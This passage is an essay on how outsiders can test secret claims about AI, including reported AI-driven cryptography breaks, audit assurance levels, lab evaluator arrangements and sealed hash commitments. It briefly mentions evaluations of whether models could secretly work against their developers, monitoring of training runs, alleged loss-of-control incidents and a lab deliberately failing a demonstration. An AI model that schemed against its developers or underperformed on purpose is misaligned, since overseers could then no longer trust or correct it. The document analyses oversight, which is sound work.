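Evidence is especially useful when it conflicts with what officials say. For example, the NSA reportedly used Mythos after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that CISA lacked access to the model, which raises doubts about how much Mythos was helping to protect civilian networks.

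Hiring decisions are harder to interpret. Transformer also mentions a report that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run its AI testing center, then changed its mind during his onboarding. This suggests that officials disagreed about the choice, but it doesn't show whether they objected to his views, his former employers or something else.

Small clues can sometimes reveal a lot when combined. In November the writer Andrew Curran noticed a workshop on lattices at MIT and a new review group of 21 researchers. According to CryptoPotato, he guessed that Claude had made progress in attacking lattice cryptography, but not enough for a practical attack. Anthropic soon announced almost exactly that. But many people were guessing that month, and some expected a solution to P versus NP, the open problem of whether answers that are easy to check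 are also easy to find. One correct guess among so many is weak evidence that the method works.

Even an independent test may not fully settle a secret claim. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) points out that a computer can verify a mathematical proof without establishing that the result has the security implications people attribute to it. To establish those implications, someone still has to work out what resources an attack on a real system would require.

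### Deciding before the secret comes out

A person can remain unsure whether a claim is true and still know what to do. A measure is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. The expected benefit is the probability of the threat, times the loss it would cause, times the share of that loss the measure would avoid. So one should act when

probability > cost ÷ (loss × share of loss avoided)

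Suppose the loss would be 20 units and a measure would avoid half of it. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1 ÷ (20 × 0.5), or 10 percent. If it costs 6 units, the threshold is 60 percent.

The reader in the encryption example raised their estimate from 20 to 33 to 75 percent. The cheap measure, such as listing where an organization uses old encryption, was worth taking at every stage, so the reader didn't need the secret evidence to decide on it. The expensive measure, such as replacing all the organization's equipment within a year, became worthwhile only at 75 percent, after the bank had acted.

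Many organizations will also have to pay for new encryption eventually. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for agencies' most important systems and 2035 for the rest. For systems under such deadlines, acting now adds only the extra cost of migrating sooner.

The size of the loss depends on what the encryption protects. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam advises security teams to consider how long their data must stay secret. A shop whose messages lose their value within a week can wait longer than a hospital that must keep patients' records private for decades.

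The formula is crude because it leaves out the chance to wait for better information, which makes permanent measures less attractive than reversible ones. It also assumes that the loss and the share avoided are known, though officials and outsiders may disagree about them more than about the probability.

### Protecting labs and nationalizing them

The same reasoning distinguishes between two proposals that people often defend with the same secret evidence. Suppose an official says that classified reports show a foreign intelligence service preparing to steal the weights of a lab's newest model.

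A legal minimum for security, along with warnings from the intelligence agencies, is a fairly small burden compared with the harm a theft could do. If this policy resembles the measure with a 10 percent threshold, the public evidence is enough to justify it. Courts have convicted an insider of economic espionage, and Anthropic admits that its protections would not stop the most capable attackers. Congress doesn't need the classified reports to justify the law, though they might help a lab decide which weaknesses to fix first.

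Stricter protection can fail the test no matter what the reports contain. Suppose clearances for every researcher would cost 3 and avoid only another tenth of the loss of 20, which is 2. The threshold probability would then be 3 ÷ 2, or 150 percent. Since no probability can exceed 100 percent, even proof of an imminent theft would not make the clearances worthwhile.

Nationalization does much more harm, because staff may leave, power becomes more concentrated and rivals may respond with sabotage. If that harm were 6 and nationalization avoided half the loss, the threshold would be 60 percent, and the decision could depend on the secret evidence. But half is a generous assumption, because foreign services would still try to steal from the lab. If nationalization avoided only a quarter of the loss, the threshold would be 120 percent, which no evidence could meet.

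Supporters can answer that the loss might be far greater than 20. If a rival's superintelligence would cause a loss of 200, and nationalization would avoid half of it at a cost of 6, it would need a probability of only 6 percent to break even. This is a serious argument, but an AI powerful enough to cause such a loss would also make a government's misuse of it far more harmful, so the cost of nationalization would rise above 6.

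An official who says "you would agree if you knew what I know" should have to say which estimate the secret information changes. Intelligence reports may well show that theft is more likely than the public thinks. They contain much less about whether a government would run a lab competently or resist the temptation to use it against opponents, so outsiders can judge those questions about as well as officials can.

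### Writing about secret claims

A writer who reports a secret claim should say what the source has seen, what the source stands to gain, and what would change the judgment. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, does part of this well. It attributes to a U.S. official the claim that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's published work, notes that the official declined to name the companies, and says the significance of their findings was unclear.

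The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes further than the NSA did. The agency wrote only that the discoveries "impact the security" of some systems. A writer can avoid this mistake by keeping the source's verb, even if the headline is duller.

A fair report of the December claims might read: "OpenAI and Anthropic, which found the weaknesses and hope to sell shares soon, say there is no immediate threat. They consulted the government on what to disclose and have not named an outside cryptographer who has checked the findings." It could add that an order to replace a particular type of encryption within weeks would suggest a greater danger, while a published method that remains far too slow to use would suggest a smaller one. Readers can then revise their view when either happens, without the writer telling them whom to trust.

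## Can secret claims be tested without being published?

Readers could rely more on a secret claim if someone they had reason to trust had examined the evidence. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson explains why this is hard to arrange in a democracy. Citizens can't hold officials to account for a policy they don't know about, but some policies stop working once everyone knows about them. Thompson argues that a secret can be legitimate if the public can debate the rules for keeping it. For example, voters can decide whether the police may use unmarked cars without learning which cars they are. By this test, the White House can justify keeping its AI benchmark secret, but not the framework for using it.

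Rahul Sagar replies in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that someone still has to check whether officials follow the rules, and that person has to see the secrets. Such overseers may come to sympathize with the officials, lack the skill to question them, or use what they learn to help their party. The public can't tell whether this has happened, because the overseers' work is secret too. Sagar concludes that leaks, though dangerous, are sometimes the only check that works.

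His objection is weaker when overseers can publish something that others can later check. The main kinds of overseer differ a good deal in their ability to do this.

| Who looks | What they may see | What they may say in public | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Classified briefings and files | Mostly what the executive branch has cleared | Officials who withhold files |
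| Cleared experts and court advocates | Files on one question or case | A conclusion, after a security review | Whoever appoints them |
| State testing institutes | Models that developers submit | Selected results | The developer or the government |
| Evaluators inside labs | Some of what the lab's staff see | Findings, with redactions | The lab |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs show them | Often nothing beyond a report to an official | Employers, and officials who sit on a complaint |

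### Legislators and cleared experts

The Senate and the House set up their intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigations revealed illegal spying on Americans. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned that people would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not reveal the interpretation. They found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Senate rules allow the committee to seek publication of a secret over the president's objection, but it has hardly ever tried.

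Officials defended the NSA's surveillance by saying it had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members hold clearances, examined the files. In January 2014 it reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board tested a secret claim and published the answer without exposing any sources. But in January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

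Since 2015, the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government. In 2018 these lawyers challenged the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages, and the judge found the rules partly unlawful. But the judge decides when to appoint one, so the court may hear only the government's side in a case that looks routine.

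In 1993, five outside cryptographers with security clearances examined Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher in an encryption chip that the government wanted the public to use. They reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. Soon after the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics found an attack that worked on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling but not on all 32, so the panel's verdict held, though narrowly. The panel's published report covered only the cipher, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the part of the system meant to guarantee the government access to messages.

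Government testing institutes do similar work on AI models, but their expertise is of little use to the public once they stop publishing, as the American institute has.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report that NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak, but evaluators may need that information to judge a risk.

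Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six employees of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticize those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text, so readers will at least know when METR thinks the company has hidden too much.

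Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but still needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the lab they examine. That removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

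OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
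- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These jobs are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's project lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo has a team of six for four months. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with a complaint about a manager would probably not go to Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that assessors can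 ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo's publication terms are better than its terms for interviews. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, which let OpenAI redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers could learn something from a refusal, because OpenAI would have been free to answer. thezvi concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge, though it plausibly meets OpenAI's weaker commitments to the White House.

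### What an audit lets someone conclude

"Independent evaluation" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong |
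|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests found no evidence that one system has a certain dangerous ability | Practice may differ from the documents, and the company may be hiding things |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its rules for this release | Secret training runs, or skillful fraud |
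| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment, or several parties colluding |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

At AAL-1, auditors test the model through the same kind of access customers have, with some safeguards switched off, and largely accept what the company tells them about everything else. At AAL-2, they interview staff across departments, repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get.

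AAL-3 depends on accounting for computing power. Suppose a lab's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year, but its records account for only 80. The chips might have been idle for the other 20, or the lab might have used them on a model that nobody told the auditors about. AAL-4 adds checks on the chips, surprise inspections and several independent teams, because it is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

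Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers because auditors can already do it and it provides more evidence than a company's own assessment. Their definition of "frontier" includes developers up to a year behind the best, for whom a longer audit may not be worthwhile. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

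This is a sensible minimum for finding careless mistakes, but it doesn't help much when readers suspect that a company is lying. According to the paper, auditors at the two lower levels are unlikely to detect deliberate deception. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain if audits become common, though this admission about the lower levels makes the paper more credible.

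METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2. It can't be AAL-3 because that level requires full access to every model, and the architecture remains off limits to METR. The OpenAI projects give deep access to a few subjects, but each is too short and narrow to support a conclusion about the whole company.

### The White House Accord and binding laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces:

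1. Monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls too.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

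Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could buy a thorough examination and another a superficial one, and both could say they had complied.

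CNA reports that the signatories met officials from the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. With these dates, outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

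Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from rules that exclude less qualified competitors, but the question is a good one. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals. The administration may prefer to leave this to the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Jay Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

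Illinois law requires frontier developers to have outside audits. A company that broke its word under the accord would risk its reputation but wouldn't be breaking the law. The legal requirement matters most when an audit is likely to go badly, because a company then has the strongest reason to cancel it. But a state can't give its auditors access to federal classified information, and the Justice Department has a task force that challenges state AI laws. Requiring an audit also doesn't ensure that it goes beyond AAL-1.

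Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have circulated a draft bill under which the federal testing center would license independent auditors with access to the labs' internal systems. The draft requires at least two audits a year. In *Control Failure*, Dillingham thinks this is too few, since the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing and the most capable models change every couple of months. He wants continuous monitoring. That would be better at catching such incidents, but evaluators who spend years inside one company may lose some of their independence.

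Lawsuits can also give outsiders access to a company's records. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A judge can order a company to give its opponent internal documents while forbidding the opponent to publish them. This process is slow, but the company doesn't choose who examines its records.

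### Whistleblowers and fixed dates

Overseers see only what someone shows them, and an employee may know what is missing. Sagar would accept an unauthorized disclosure if it reveals real wrongdoing, rests on strong evidence, doesn't pose a disproportionate risk to the public and is no broader than necessary. He would prefer whistleblowers to give their names, so that others can judge their motives, but recognizes that many would then suffer retaliation.

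American intelligence employees can legally take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who can pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 an official used this channel to report Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld it from Congress. It reached Congress and the public within weeks, partly because someone had leaked the dispute outside this channel.

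A fixed date for disclosure depends less on anyone's courage, but it can still be postponed. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017 unless the president objected, and Trump and Biden both postponed part of the release. A 25-year wait would also be useless for most AI claims, since a model is out of date within a year or two. Google's Project Zero is a better precedent. It normally publishes a software flaw 90 days after reporting it to the manufacturer, sometimes with a short extension. Everyone knows the deadline in advance, and the manufacturer can't extend it indefinitely.

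### Sealed commitments

Someone who can't publish a finding yet can still prove later that they had it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of scrambled letters and revealed the sentence two years later. Scrambling is a poor method, as Charles Hoskinson found when someone worked out the title of Anthropic's lattice paper overnight. A cryptographic hash does the same job much better. It is a calculation that turns any file into a short code, which is 64 characters long in the common version called SHA-256. It works like this:

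1. An agency writes down exactly what it knows and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It calculates the file's hash.
3. It publishes the hash in several places, so that nobody can change the date or the code afterward.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes the file, including the random number.
5. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If the codes match, the agency had that text on that date.

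Nobody can work backward from the hash to the text, but without the random number an outsider could guess the text by hashing a few thousand likely sentences, such as "P-256 is broken", and looking for a match. The agency can't swap in a different file later, because finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

A hash doesn't show that the sealed statement is true. An agency could also seal ten contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true, or never open an embarrassing file. To prevent this, it could number its commitments, announce when it will open each one and leave a copy of each file with a court. Anthropic used hashes when it announced Mythos Preview, sealing reports on flaws it could not yet describe safely.

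### What would have helped with the encryption warnings

A panel of cryptographers with security clearances would have helped most. It could have told the public whether the discoveries gave a rich state a usable attack or only a theoretical one, without describing the method. The Cryptography Incident Review Group had just done this kind of work on Anthropic's lattice papers. Even a finding that left out the method would have given attackers a hint about where to look, but the NSA had already revealed in its warning that something was there. Each extra reader increases the risk that someone leaks the secret or trades Bitcoin on it, so the panel would have needed to be small, and its members would have had to agree not to trade.

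The companies could also have shown what their methods can do. An outsider could create a new elliptic-curve key and give the lab only the public part. If the lab returned the secret part, anyone could verify it in moments without learning how the lab found it. A method too slow for a full-size key could still be demonstrated on a smaller one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the method cuts the work for a 256-bit curve from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, and that the exponent shrinks in proportion to the size of the key. A 160-bit curve would then take about 2⁶² steps instead of 2⁸⁰, and the machine in that example would need a few seconds instead of two weeks. A failed test would prove little, because the lab could fail on purpose.

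In March 2026, Google researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to show that they had a more efficient quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography while keeping its design secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical technique for proving a statement without revealing why it is true. A lab might be able to do the same for a new method, though preparing such a proof can take considerable work.

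The other designs would have added less. Legislators could have asked the NSA when it learned of the weaknesses, but might not have been allowed to repeat the answer. METR might have been able to establish when Anthropic made its discovery and how quickly it told the government, but judging the mathematics takes cryptographers. OpenAI's assessors had been brought in to study other subjects. A whistleblower would have had little to report unless someone was concealing wrongdoing.

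If the agencies had sealed their full assessment with a hash on 2 December, the public could one day compare it with the reassuring statement they issued that day, though the hash would not have helped anyone judge in December how worried to be. Likewise, a note sealed in 2015 could have shown what the NSA knew when it dropped 256-bit curves, but a hash made now can't. If the expert panel also sealed its reasoning, the public could eventually check the panel, which would partly answer Sagar's worry about overseers who work in secret.
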